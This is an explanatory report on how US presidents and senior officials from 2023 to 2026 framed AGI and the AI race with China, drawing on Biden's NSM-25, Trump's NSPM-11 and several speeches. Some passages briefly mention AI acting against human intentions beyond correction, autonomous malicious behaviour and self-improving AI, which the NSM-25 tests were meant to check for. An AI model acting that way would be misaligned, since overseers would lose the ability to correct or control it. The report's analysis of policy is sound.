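# What US presidents and senior officials have said about AGI and its strategic stakes, 2023–2026

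## What do officials mean by AGI, superintelligence and winning the AI race?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or beats people at almost any cognitive task. Since 2023, the Biden and Trump administrations have both treated leadership in advanced AI as a matter of national power, and both have seen China as the country that might take the lead from the United States. It is much less clear what they think would happen if China did. Officials who fear losing export markets and officials who fear the end of American self-government often use the same words to say that the United States must win the AI race.

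### The vocabulary

Specialists disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, defines it as AI at the level of the average person, good enough to replace people in white-collar jobs. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, says in the interview Chivvis and Kahl (2025), *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*, that Silicon Valley most commonly uses the term for a model as smart as the smartest humans across a wide range of tasks. He adds that nobody has agreed on a meaning.

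The stakes depend on how demanding the definition of AGI is. A machine that does an average office worker's job would mainly affect wages and growth, while one that matches the best minds in every field would also affect weapons and espionage. Not everyone will notice when someone builds AGI. R. David Edelman, a technology adviser in the Obama White House, argued in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that a form of AGI may already exist and that there will be no formal announcement of it.

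Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly everything. Even foreign-policy specialists confuse it with AGI. When Kahl first mentioned AGI, his interviewer glossed it as "super intelligence", and Kahl had to distinguish the two. In September 2026, Trump renamed all AI "super intelligence", although the word already had a meaning, as *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* (Walker, 2026) pointed out. The White House's *Lead the World in SI* accordingly uses "national SI strategy" to mean a strategy for AI in general. The rest of this report uses "superintelligence", written as one word, in its older sense.

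Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers change every few months. Loss of control means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways that people cannot stop or correct. It is an established research topic, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, has a separate section on assessing this risk.

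Officials rarely define AGI and often avoid the word. In clips that opened a Brookings discussion, Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called the United States "an AI superpower", and his Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Neither clip mentions AGI, so a listener has to guess whether "AI" means chatbots and factory software or a machine that could rival the human mind.

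### Why China, and which race

Officials of both parties regard China as the only country able to displace the United States as the world's leading power. Kahl dates that view to Trump's first term, when the 2017 and 2018 strategy documents made great-power competition the priority again after years of counterterrorism. Biden's Pentagon kept the idea and called China the "pacing challenge", the military against which it measured its own progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described the fear of China dominating through AI as one of the few beliefs Trump and Biden share.

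China is also close behind. In November 2025, Kahl estimated that its best models were about six months behind the best American ones. He said that a year or two earlier he would have put the gap at one or two years. The gap in computing power was larger. The United States and American cloud companies had about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing, and China had about 15 percent.

"The race" can mean several different races. Chivvis and Kahl between them count five: reaching the frontier, using AI across the economy, supplying it to other countries, bringing it into government and the armed forces, and a race to the bottom, which Kahl wants everyone to avoid. Kahl thought the United States was ahead at the frontier, but that in almost every other race the contest was much closer or China was winning. An official who boasts of a big lead and one who warns of defeat may therefore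 both be right if they are talking about different races.

Graylin hears one argument all over Washington for why the frontier race carries the highest stakes, though he rejects it. According to this argument, a laboratory that reaches AGI would set it to work on improving AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, would run at machine speed rather than the speed of human programmers and quickly lead to superintelligence. The owner of that superintelligence could break into any bank, power grid or encrypted system, and would therefore hold what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage.

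Whether a lead decides the race depends on how long the middle step takes. A six-month lead could be decisive if that step takes weeks, but the follower has time to catch up if it takes many years. Graylin expects it to be slow because intelligence alone yields little new knowledge without data and real-world experiments. That objection seems stronger for drugs or weapons than for software, where a machine can run many of its own experiments.

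It is also unclear whether China is pursuing the same goal. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, calls the Chinese "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously but mostly want to use it in factories, hospitals and government offices. Some Chinese founders talk about AGI, but if Chan is right about the overall balance, the United States could reach AGI first and still fall behind in putting AI to practical use, which matters more to China.

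Kahl sees wide agreement in Washington on competing with China, but none on what end state would count as winning. Some hawks hope to contain the Chinese Communist Party until it collapses, as the Soviet Union did. Kahl thinks this is infeasible and probably reckless, and would settle for the United States staying in control of its own destiny.

### The speakers

Nine people supply most of the statements that matter.

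| Speaker | Office | Time in office |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | President | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| Kamala Harris | Vice president | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| Jake Sullivan | National security adviser | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI | Until January 2025 |
| Donald Trump | President | January 2017 to January 2021, and since January 2025 |
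| JD Vance | Vice president | Since January 2025 |
| David Sacks | White House AI and crypto "czar" | January 2025 to March 2026 |
| Michael Kratsios | Science and technology adviser to the president | Since 2025 |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Since January 2025 |

The dates of statements matter most for Sacks, a venture capitalist, because he went from White House official to outside adviser. Trump picked him on 5 December 2024, according to Lai and Lowenkron (2024) in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*. His departure became public in late March 2026. He had used up the 130 days of service that the law allows a special government employee, according to Mitchell (2026) in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. He now co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers with Kratsios.

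In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Vance and Bessent also sit on it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

### How much a statement commits the government

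A president's aside at a golf course and a memorandum with his signature are different kinds of evidence. In descending order of authority:

1. A signed directive tells agencies what to do. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, begins with a list of the officials it instructs, among them the vice president and the secretaries of state, the treasury and defense. It had a legal pedigree too: Biden's executive order of October 2023 required it, as CSIS's *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* notes.
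2. A strategy document sets out aims and recommends policies, but most of it needs further orders before anything happens. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 belongs here. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) presents it as a strategy for a new era of AI "dominance".
3. In a prepared speech, staff have usually weighed the wording and the speaker has chosen to deliver it. An example is Trump's declaration at an AI summit, which the White House posted online, that America started the AI race and "is going to win it".
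4. An interview or off-the-cuff remark shows what comes to the speaker's mind, though the exact words may be an accident. Social media posts belong at this level as well, unless they announce an act of government, as Trump's post about the new task force did.
5. Words spoken after leaving office bind nobody. Kahl's interview is one case. Words from before taking office are no more binding, such as Trump's 2024 conversation with the YouTuber Logan Paul. Smith (2025), in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, quotes him there as saying of AI that "we have to take the lead over China" and be "very careful with it".

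This ranking reflects how firmly each kind of statement commits the government. The ranking for candour may well be the reverse, since a directive has passed through many hands and a former official has fewer people to please. Kahl doubts that Trump ever believed in the 2017 and 2018 strategies that his own administration issued. When a directive and a remark conflict, the directive is the better guide to policy, though the remark sometimes better reflects what the speaker thinks.

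### Four readings of the stakes

No administration has published a scale for how bad a Chinese lead in AGI would be, so the one below is this reference's own. Officials might well disagree with their placement on it.

| Reading | What does the United States lose? | Can it win it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic setback | Markets, growth, the power to set standards | Yes |
| Strategic loss | Military or political power, to a serious degree | Yes, though slowly and at a high price |
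| Decisive lead | An advantage that passes to the rival for good | No |
| Existential stake | Survival | No |

Officials' statements about survival also differ in whose survival is at stake and whether the danger comes from China's AI or from AI itself.

The first two rows have a precedent in 5G, the current generation of mobile networks. Edelman recalls the "despair" of American security officials at relying on equipment made elsewhere. The United States had lost ground in manufacturing and standards, which some officials also saw as a security problem, but a country can end such a dependence in time. A warning that Chinese AI could tip the military balance around Taiwan would be a claim of strategic loss. It becomes a claim about a decisive lead only if the speaker adds that the balance could never tip back. The argument from self-improving AI gives a reason to add this, so it matters whether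 an official mentions AGI or just AI.

"Existential" needs the most care because people use it for two unrelated fears. When Axios wrote in June 2025 that China and AI supremacy were merging into "one existential threat", it meant the threat of a world dominated by communist China. Researchers at the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI who raised the alarm in September 2026 meant the threat of AI itself destroying humanity. Walker reports that one of them put the chance of this above 10 percent, whoever builds the AI.

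The first fear is a reason to speed up and the second a reason to slow down, and a person can have either without the other. Trump has called the second a hoax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*, while insisting that the US must stay ahead of China. AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) also reports his view that winning would help to address the technology's risks.

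Trump's best-known line on the subject is "Whoever wins AI wins," which he told reporters in Ireland in September 2026, according to ChinaTechNews (2026), in *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*. In that line he claimed that there will be a winner, but he didn't specify how long the victory would last or whether the prize is the world market for AI, military superiority or a permanent hold on both. The line therefore fits an economic setback, a strategic loss and a decisive lead about equally well. It doesn't support an existential reading, because nothing in it suggests that the loser would cease to exist. Showing that Trump meant more than this would require another statement from him.

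Reporters often describe the stakes in stronger terms than Trump's quoted words support. In July 2026 Trump told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race". Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026) introduces that quote with a paraphrase saying the leading country would gain "a decisive global advantage". The word "decisive" is the news agency's. Walker likewise writes that Trump framed the race with China as existential, but she quotes no line in which he says American survival is at stake. A statement therefore has to be classified by the speaker's own words, and a paraphrase is at most a hint about tone.

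### Why public words are weak evidence of belief

Even an exact quotation shows only what an official chose to say in public, which may differ from what the official believes. Officials speak to voters, Congress, companies, allies and Beijing at once, and each audience needs to hear something different. Congress funds urgent problems, allies want to know that the United States will stay ahead, and companies want to know that it will leave them alone. Beijing may see an admission of weakness as an opportunity, or a boast as a threat.

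What officials promise one audience can cause them trouble with another. In December 2025 Trump promised technology executives at the White House "total dominance in technology". Fortune (2025) reported that promise alongside the previous month's elections, in which anger over data centers and electricity bills had helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey. By September 2026, Walker reports, Trump's advisers were warning that distrust of AI could hurt Republicans in the midterms. A president in that position has a reason to talk about China whatever he thinks of AGI, because it is easier to campaign on a foreign rival than on data centers and electricity bills.

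Edelman goes further, saying that in the United States the race is more an after-the-fact rationalization than the motive for most policy. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, observes that the Trump administration often uses the race to explain its drive to produce more energy and limit regulation of AI companies. Both policies have backers who would want them even if China had no AI industry, so a speech about beating China is, by itself, poor evidence that the speaker believes AGI would decide the contest. The fear of China may still be sincere, and Edelman grants that some people on both sides do see a race.

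An official's claim is more credible when repeated to audiences with opposite interests than when made only to one friendly audience. It is also more credible when it goes against the speaker's interests, as when an administration that is courting the AI industry warns about loss of control.

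## What did Biden's 2024 national security memorandum say the United States stood to lose?

NSM-25, which Biden signed on 24 October 2024, warned of a serious loss of US military and political strength if rivals pulled ahead in AI. It did not call that loss permanent or mention AGI.

The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long by CSIS's count. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, found more than 80 tasks that it requires of agencies, many of them about hiring, procurement and computing power. The main case for this work is in section 1, which takes up about two pages of the official edition.

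### The argument of section 1

Biden's memorandum starts its argument with history, saying that American security agencies came through earlier technological shifts well because they pioneered radar, GPS and nuclear propulsion to gain "a decisive edge". This is the only place the public text calls an advantage decisive, and other powers also mastered all three technologies.

The memorandum calls AI an "era-defining technology" and warns of two dangers that don't depend on which country is ahead. People could misuse AI in ways that threaten American security, strengthen authoritarian rule and weaken the international order. AI could also do harm "even without malicious intent" if it lacks sufficient protections.

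The memorandum said that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but that the forces behind recent progress "show little sign of abating". It listed better algorithms, more efficient hardware, industry's growing willingness to invest, and larger training datasets. It concluded that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose", which is the closest the argument comes to AGI. It gave no date, and no level of ability at which the contest with other countries would change in kind.

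The memorandum said that if the government is too slow to use AI for national security, or fails to make American AI safe and trustworthy, it "risks losing ground to strategic competitors". It said that losing the technological edge would "greatly harm American national security", undermine foreign policy and erode safety, human rights and democratic norms around the world. In this passage, the United States would lose ground through its own slowness. It could have the best models and still fall behind by not using them, even if no Chinese laboratory achieved anything extraordinary.

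Shaw's summary broadens the memorandum's warning about losing the US edge in AI. He writes that a lost edge could "bolster authoritarianism worldwide" and weaken the rules-based order, but the memorandum lists those as consequences of misusing AI. Its list of harms from losing the edge is separate, though both lists include harm to democracy and human rights.

### The missing words

The memorandum does not contain the words "AGI", "superintelligence", "existential" or "China". It refers instead to "competitors", "adversaries" and "foreign states".

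The memorandum doesn't name China, but this reveals little, because officials used the name freely when they briefed reporters the evening before the release. One official said in the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024) that slow adoption could expose the country to "a strategic surprise by our rivals, such as China". CSIS reads most of the document as a plan for outcompeting China, but adds that some provisions might support diplomacy with Beijing, which would be a good reason to leave the name out.

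The absence of the term "AGI" is more informative, since no official used it in the briefing or the launch speech either. The memorandum does define a frontier model, as "a general-purpose AI system near the cutting-edge of performance" on public benchmarks. That definition is relative. Some model will always be near the cutting edge, so one country can trail another for decades without either reaching a threshold that settles the competition. The usual argument for a decisive lead, which rests on self-improving AI, requires such a threshold.

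Both omissions are from the public part of the memorandum. Its classified annex covers, among other things, "countering adversary use of AI", and an official on the press call said it "primarily addresses adversary threats". The annex evidently contains orders as well as analysis, because Biden told agencies to report every year on the tasks it assigned them.

The administration therefore probably put its fullest account of what a rival might do with AI in the classified annex. The annex may discuss a Chinese AGI, or it may deal only with hacking and drones. Maher Bitar, a senior official on the National Security Council staff, said in June 2024 that the memorandum would be "speaking to many audiences at once" and that a portion would stay secret, according to CSIS. The public text is good evidence of what the administration wanted agencies, companies, allies and Beijing to hear, but much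 weaker evidence of the worst case officials had in mind.

### The danger from AI itself

The memorandum warns both that the United States could fall behind and that AI systems could do damage through misuse or by accident. Biden gave much of the work on misuse and accidents to the AI Safety Institute, a new body in the Commerce Department, and ordered agencies to develop tests for particular dangers.

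| Danger | Who tests for it | Deadline after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Help with cyberattacks | National Security Agency, with the AI Safety Institute | 120 days to build classified tests |
| Nuclear and radiological risks | Department of Energy | 120 days to build tests, 180 for first evaluations |
| Help with chemical and biological weapons | Energy and Homeland Security departments, with the AI Safety Institute | 210 days for a plan of classified tests |
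| Malicious behaviour that a model carries out by itself | AI Safety Institute | 180 days, on at least two frontier models |
| Automated building of other models with dangerous abilities | AI Safety Institute | 180 days, on at least two frontier models |

The institute was also to run its own preliminary tests on those two or more models before their release, checking for cyber, chemical and biological dangers.

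The test in the last row comes close to recursive self-improvement, the process that is supposed to turn a short lead into a decisive one. The drafters evidently knew that AI might one day build AI, but the memorandum treats this ability as a hazard to test for before a company releases a model and doesn't mention it in the passages on foreign competitors. Those passages were the natural place to say that the first country to automate AI research would win for good, if the drafters believed it.

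The memorandum also does not use the phrase "loss of control". Its definition of AI safety covers "unintended behavior of AI models" as well as misuse and accidents, which could include a system that acts against human intentions, but it does not suggest that such a system could endanger humanity. The institute was to contact a developer when people could use a model to "harm public safety significantly", a threshold far below human extinction.

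The tests also didn't bind anyone outside government. They depended on "private sector cooperation", and if the institute found a danger, it could inform the developer and recommend a remedy but couldn't block the release. Colin Shea-Blymyer of CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the institute lacked significant funding and staff. A president cannot create broad regulatory powers by memorandum, and the officials on the press call said that proposals for regulation were with Congress, so these limits don't necessarily show that the White House took the dangers lightly.

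The administration denied that there was much tension between speed and caution. Section 1 of the memorandum presents neglecting safety as one way to lose ground. Officials told reporters that agencies experiment less when they don't know what law and policy allow, so clear prohibitions would speed up AI adoption.

This is convincing when an intelligence analyst hesitates to rely on an untested tool, but less so when a model turns out to be able to build dangerous successors, because the safe course might then be to wait while rivals carry on. The memorandum had no rule for that case. A companion framework on how agencies may use AI settled some smaller conflicts, sometimes in favor of using AI and sometimes in favor of caution. CSIS notes that an agency's chief AI officer could waive safeguards that created "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but the framework also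 forbade agencies to remove humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

### Sullivan's launch speech

Jake Sullivan presented the memorandum to rising military and intelligence leaders at the National Defense University in Washington on the day it was released. His speech, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (Sullivan, 2024), was more open than the memorandum about how far AI might advance.

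He began with how fast AI was advancing. By 2018, he said, scientists had worked out the structures of around 150,000 proteins, sometimes spending years on a single one. By 2022, Google DeepMind had used AI to predict hundreds of millions of structures. He asked the officers to imagine the same pace in rocketry, stealth and nuclear physics, and warned that a given military or intelligence application could look "fundamentally different six weeks from now".

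Sullivan then described a disagreement among the scientists and company heads he had met over four years. Some expected AI's abilities to keep growing exponentially, "building on themselves", perhaps well within the decade. Others thought progress had plateaued or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. Sullivan did not choose between these views, but called the degree of uncertainty "unprecedented" and said his job was to prepare the government for every point on the spectrum.

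This passage helps explain why the memorandum did not declare that AGI would decide the contest with China. Its orders had to make sense whether or not something like AGI arrived by 2030. Faster procurement, more electricity and better protection against spies are useful in either case, but such a declaration would have tied the policy to one end of the spectrum.

Sullivan spoke more directly about China than the memorandum did. He accused Beijing of using AI to repress its people, spread misinformation and undermine the security of the United States and its allies. He said China was raising its science and technology budget by 10 percent a year while US federal funding for civilian research had fallen. He also defended talking to Beijing. Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in San Francisco to a dialogue on AI risk, and experts from both governments had met in Geneva in May 2024 for what he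 called a "candid and constructive" first conversation.

Sullivan's account of what the United States could lose was mostly about military power. "Our lead is not guaranteed," he said. Rivals with worse models could still use AI against American forces and allies if they deployed it faster. He compared this to having the best team but losing because it never took the field. He also said AI could reduce or "entirely" erode advantages that the United States had built over decades in space and under the sea. Losing the undersea advantage would be grave because American submarines carry a large part of the country's nuclear deterrent, though Sullivan did not make that connection.

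He also feared losing other countries to Chinese technology. Governments that bought China's digital infrastructure might go down a road from which it would be "expensive and difficult to return". His wording implies that they could still reverse the decision.

### What outside experts made of it

Experts disagreed about how seriously the memorandum takes very capable AI. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston, analysts at CSIS, made the largest claims for it, arguing that it is "squarely concerned with frontier AI models" and mostly leaves out the older technology behind face recognition and similar tools. Officials told them that early American strategies for nuclear weapons and space had directly inspired the memorandum. As an example, they cited NSC-68, the 1950 paper that recommended a massive arms buildup in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. They admitted that the analogy is imperfect,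 because Biden was not proposing an arms buildup.

Allen and Goldston of CSIS also thought the memorandum showed that the larger reason for the October 2022 chip controls was the strategic importance of frontier AI itself. At the time, the administration had justified the controls mainly by citing China's military use of advanced chips, especially in work on weapons of mass destruction. Some allies found this an incomplete explanation for reversing 25 years of trade policy.

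Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, annotated the memorandum line by line in the center's *Noteworthy* (2024). Caleb Withers read the forecast in section 1 as a call to prepare for dramatic advances. He expected companies to train models by 2030 with at least 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and thought it would be reckless not to prepare. His colleague Paul Scharre saw "enormous geopolitical implications" in the shift toward larger and more general models.

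Scharre wrote that the best American laboratories might be 18 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, but that this lead "doesn't amount to much" when the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in using AI. His objection supports the drafters' argument about adoption. It also counts against reading the memorandum as a plan to reach AGI first, because an earlier breakthrough would do little for armed forces that took five years to adopt it.

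Sam Bresnick of CSET was more sceptical. He saw a "fear of strategic surprise" in the memorandum but noted that it did not specify the military applications that frontier models would make possible. He wrote that uses in logistics and command decisions were plausible but largely unproven. The memorandum also left out smaller models that run on drones, which already had many applications. He thought the administration was right to worry about one Chinese use of AI, which was to speed up decisions in battle. The Chinese army's centralised command may slow these decisions, and some Chinese experts hope that AI could fix this.

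These readings are partly compatible. CSIS and CNAS are right that the drafters planned for systems much stronger than those of 2024, and Bresnick is right that they never explained how such systems would win a war. Showing that a lead is decisive requires that explanation. The comparison with nuclear strategy does not supply it, because people in 1950 already knew what an atomic bomb did to a city.

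### Which reading fits

The public text of Biden's 2024 national security memorandum describes a strategic loss. Its central sentence is about serious damage to security, foreign policy and democratic norms, and uses the verbs "harm", "undermine" and "erode". Each verb describes damage that can be large or small and that a country could later repair. The phrase "losing ground" also suggests a contest that continues afterward.

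Biden's 2024 national security memorandum presented the potential loss as more serious than an economic setback. Biden asked for a study of the AI industry's competitive position, and the memorandum listed economic growth among the benefits of leadership, between military applications and "avoiding strategic surprise". But its sentence on the consequences of ceding the US edge did not mention markets.

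The phrase about surprise is the best support for reading the memorandum as a warning about a decisive lead. A rival's sudden leap could leave no time to respond, and the drafters' interest in nuclear precedents suggests they had considered this. Still, a country can survive a surprise, as the United States did when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Other parts of the memorandum fit poorly with a contest that ends abruptly. It assumed that rivals could close a gap by stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, so any lead could be temporary. It also called for a strategy on international norms, including guidance on "engaging with competitors", and required annual progress reports for at least five years.

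The reading that the stakes were existential has the least support. The memorandum expresses concern for democracy and human rights abroad, but it does not say that the American state might fall. It calls for testing for dangers that include weapons that could kill very large numbers of people, but even there it does not mention the survival of humanity. This classification is fairly secure on the public wording alone, though the secret annex could change it.

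### What became of it under Trump

Biden issued the memorandum 88 days before Trump's inauguration. The deadlines for all the tests in the table fell after the inauguration, so Trump, who had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, would decide whether the tests happened. On his first day, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that had required the memorandum, but left the memorandum in force. In the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), he told his national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from the Biden years and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

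Nothing replaced the memorandum for more than a year. In Just Security's *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, a podcast about the new administration's early moves, the interviewer listed it among the Biden policies still in place. Shaw had expected Trump to drop the provisions on bias and discrimination first and to keep or strengthen those aimed at China, though he thought a complete repeal was possible.

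On 5 June 2026, Trump rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance" and replaced it with a six-page memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), called Biden's document "outdated" and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers.

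The complaint about suppliers arose from a recent dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Jack Shanahan, who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, said in Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* that there was "absolutely no question" that the new memorandum came from this dispute. Trump was therefore trying to prevent one loss quite different from Biden's, in which an American company switched off or restricted an AI system that soldiers depended on.

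Shanahan nevertheless saw no dramatic break with NSM-25. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, which former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz wrote with Nguyen, also describes "more continuity than change". Horowitz helped write the Biden-era policies, so he has some reason to see them as surviving. The judgement seems fair for military and intelligence uses of AI, since both presidents wanted rapid adoption, testing and commanders who answer for the results.

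The differences are larger on rights and on the dangers of AI itself. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, EPIC objects that Trump removed Biden's framework of prohibited and high-risk uses without replacing it. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, describes a move from voluntary testing by a civilian body to testing inside the security agencies. NSPM-11 requires the government's own systems to be reliable and controllable, but it does not order tests of whether commercial models can help with biological weapons or build other models.

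Trump's new memorandum, NSPM-11, doesn't mention AGI or China either, and it also orders a classified annex within 90 days. But its goal is more ambitious. NSM-25 used "decisive" to describe the achievements of radar and GPS, while NSPM-11 promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". If the United States can secure such an advantage, a rival presumably could too, so NSPM-11 comes closer than NSM-25 to the idea of a decisive lead. Trump doesn't draw that inference, and most of his orders concern procurement, training and computing facilities.

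## How did Biden, Harris and their advisers speak about AGI and China?

Biden and Harris never mentioned AGI in the major speeches that set out their AI policy. Until Biden's last week as president, they also largely kept AI apart from China in those speeches, treating AI as something to govern and China as a rival to manage. Their advisers were more explicit after January 2025. Sullivan published a plan that allows for superintelligence, and Ben Buchanan, who had been the White House's special adviser on AI, said that something close to AGI would probably arrive while Trump was president.

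### The executive order and the London speech

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main action on AI, on 30 October 2023. The White House fact sheet, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), begins with America leading the way in "seizing the promise and managing the risks" of AI. It then lists safety standards, privacy, civil rights, and protections for consumers and workers before turning to innovation and American leadership abroad.

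*Remarks on Signing an Executive Order* (Biden and Harris, 2023), the official transcript of the ceremony, has the same emphasis. Biden predicted more technological change in the next ten years, "maybe the next 5", than in the previous fifty. His examples of AI in use were weather forecasts, the Webb space telescope and directions for commuters. He warned about hackers, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, biased decisions about housing and jobs, and deepfakes. He told the audience he had watched a fake of himself and wondered when he had said those things.

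Biden's strongest promise was to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense, to "make companies prove" that the most powerful models were safe before anyone could use them. The duties he went on to describe were lighter than the licensing system this suggested. Companies had to tell the government about large systems they were developing and share their test results, but he didn't say what would happen to a company whose model failed.

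Biden named no rival at the ceremony. He came closest when he spoke of keeping cutting-edge AI chips from "being used to undermine our national security", without saying by whom. When he spoke of American leadership, he mostly meant writing rules that others would follow, which doesn't require a technical lead, though one would presumably help. He said foreign leaders kept asking him whether the United States would "show the way in AI". Harris, introducing him, said America could build a global consensus as no other country could.

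Two days later Harris spoke at the US embassy in London, the day before she joined an AI safety summit hosted by the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In the transcript, Harris (2023), *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, she addressed the word "existential" more directly than anyone else at the top of the administration. She began with its usual sense, saying that AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and help people make biological weapons that endanger millions. People call these threats existential, she said, because they "could endanger the very existence of humanity". She accepted that they were profound and called for global action against them.

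Harris then applied the word "existential" more broadly. She described an old man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes, and a young father in prison because facial recognition misidentified him. Each time, she asked whether this was not existential for the person or the family. She also called it existential for democracy when the public can no longer tell fact from fiction. She concluded that AI safety had to cover "the full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals.

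Harris had a fair point, since these harms were already happening and the catastrophes were not. But the wider meaning makes the word much less useful for ranking dangers. If a government applies it to both an engineered plague and a wrongful arrest, readers can't tell which the government would deal with first or how much it would spend to prevent either.

Under both of her meanings, the danger Harris described in the London speech comes from people who misuse AI, careless institutions, and companies that put profit ahead of their customers. She didn't mention a rival country's AI or AI that escapes human control, which is what many researchers have in mind when they talk about extinction. Her remedies for these dangers were a new AI Safety Institute, laws from Congress, and a set of commitments on military AI that 30 other countries had joined.

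Britain had invited China to the summit, which partly explains the silence about China there. Harris spoke differently to a domestic audience in August 2024, when she accepted the Democratic nomination for president. She promised that the country would lead on space and AI and that America, not China, would win the competition for the 21st century. She didn't say what losing would mean.

### Biden brings AI and China together

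Biden's last speech to the United Nations, on 24 September 2024, dealt with China and AI in separate passages (Biden, 2024, *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*). He discussed China first, as a competitor whose rivalry with the United States must not "veer into conflict", and said in one clause that America was protecting its most advanced technologies so that nobody could use them against it or its partners. He turned to AI much later, after the wars in Gaza and Sudan, food aid and reform of the Security Council.

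By then Biden expected the burst of technological change within "2 to 10 years". He said AI would alter "our ways of war" along with life and work, and that it brought risks ranging from disinformation to new pathogens. He admitted that nothing was certain about how it would develop. He said countries and companies were racing "to uncertain frontiers" and concluded that work on safety had to be equally urgent. He didn't tell the assembly that the United States had to win. He probably had China in mind, among others, when he warned that AI might hand dictators "more powerful shackles", but the warning didn't name any country.

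The national security memorandum followed a month later, with its warning about losing ground to unnamed competitors. Biden himself did not make his plainest link between AI and China until the week before he left office, and it took him two attempts.

In the first speech, at the State Department on 13 January 2025, Biden said of AI, "We are in the lead and we must stay in the lead" (Biden and Blinken, 2025, *Remarks by President Biden and Secretary of State Antony Blinken*). He also said the country must not let AI move offshore "as we once did with computer chips". The comparison gives some indication of how bad he thought that would be. When chip manufacturing moved abroad, the United States lost jobs and became dependent on foreign factories. But Biden also boasted that week that his policies were bringing those factories home, so by his own account the loss of chip manufacturing was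 reversible.

He brought up China moments later, in a passage on clean energy. He said Beijing was trying to dominate that industry and the United States "must win that contest". He also called climate change "the single greatest existential threat to humanity". He did not link either the contest or the existential threat to AI.

Two days later, Biden discussed AI and China together in his farewell address, which *Policy* magazine printed as Biden (2025), *‘I Want to Warn the Country’*. He called AI the most consequential technology "of our time, perhaps of all time". In 2023 he had said only "our time". He said that nothing offered greater possibilities and risks for the economy, security and humanity, and that without safeguards AI could threaten Americans' rights, privacy and way of life. He also said that "America — not China" had to lead the development of AI because it was the land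 of liberty.

Biden gave a political reason. Just before the sentence about China, he said that in the age of AI "the people must govern", and the passage is part of a warning about concentrated power at home, where he feared a "tech-industrial complex" of very rich companies. On this argument, a Chinese lead would be bad because an authoritarian government would shape the technology. Biden didn't say how much damage that would do or whether it would last, so he could have meant a strategic loss or something worse. He used "existential" once that evening, again about climate change.

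### Sullivan's warnings on leaving office

On the day of Biden's State Department speech, a reporter asked Sullivan to name the greatest threat to national security that the Trump administration would inherit. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025), he said he could easily have answered China or Russia. He instead named the "breathtaking speed" with which AI would transform the world, and said that it would work either for the United States or against it. This was an unusual ranking for a sitting national security adviser, because American strategy documents had focused on those two countries since 2017.

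In a telephone interview with Axios, published with three days of his term left, he said that failure to handle AI well could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative". He listed the spread of very lethal weapons to many more people, a massive loss of jobs and an avalanche of misinformation. He was struck by how much of the capability belonged to private companies, since atomic weapons and the early space programme had belonged to governments. He thought Washington would need a new kind of relationship with the companies. He also said that he was "not an AI doomer".

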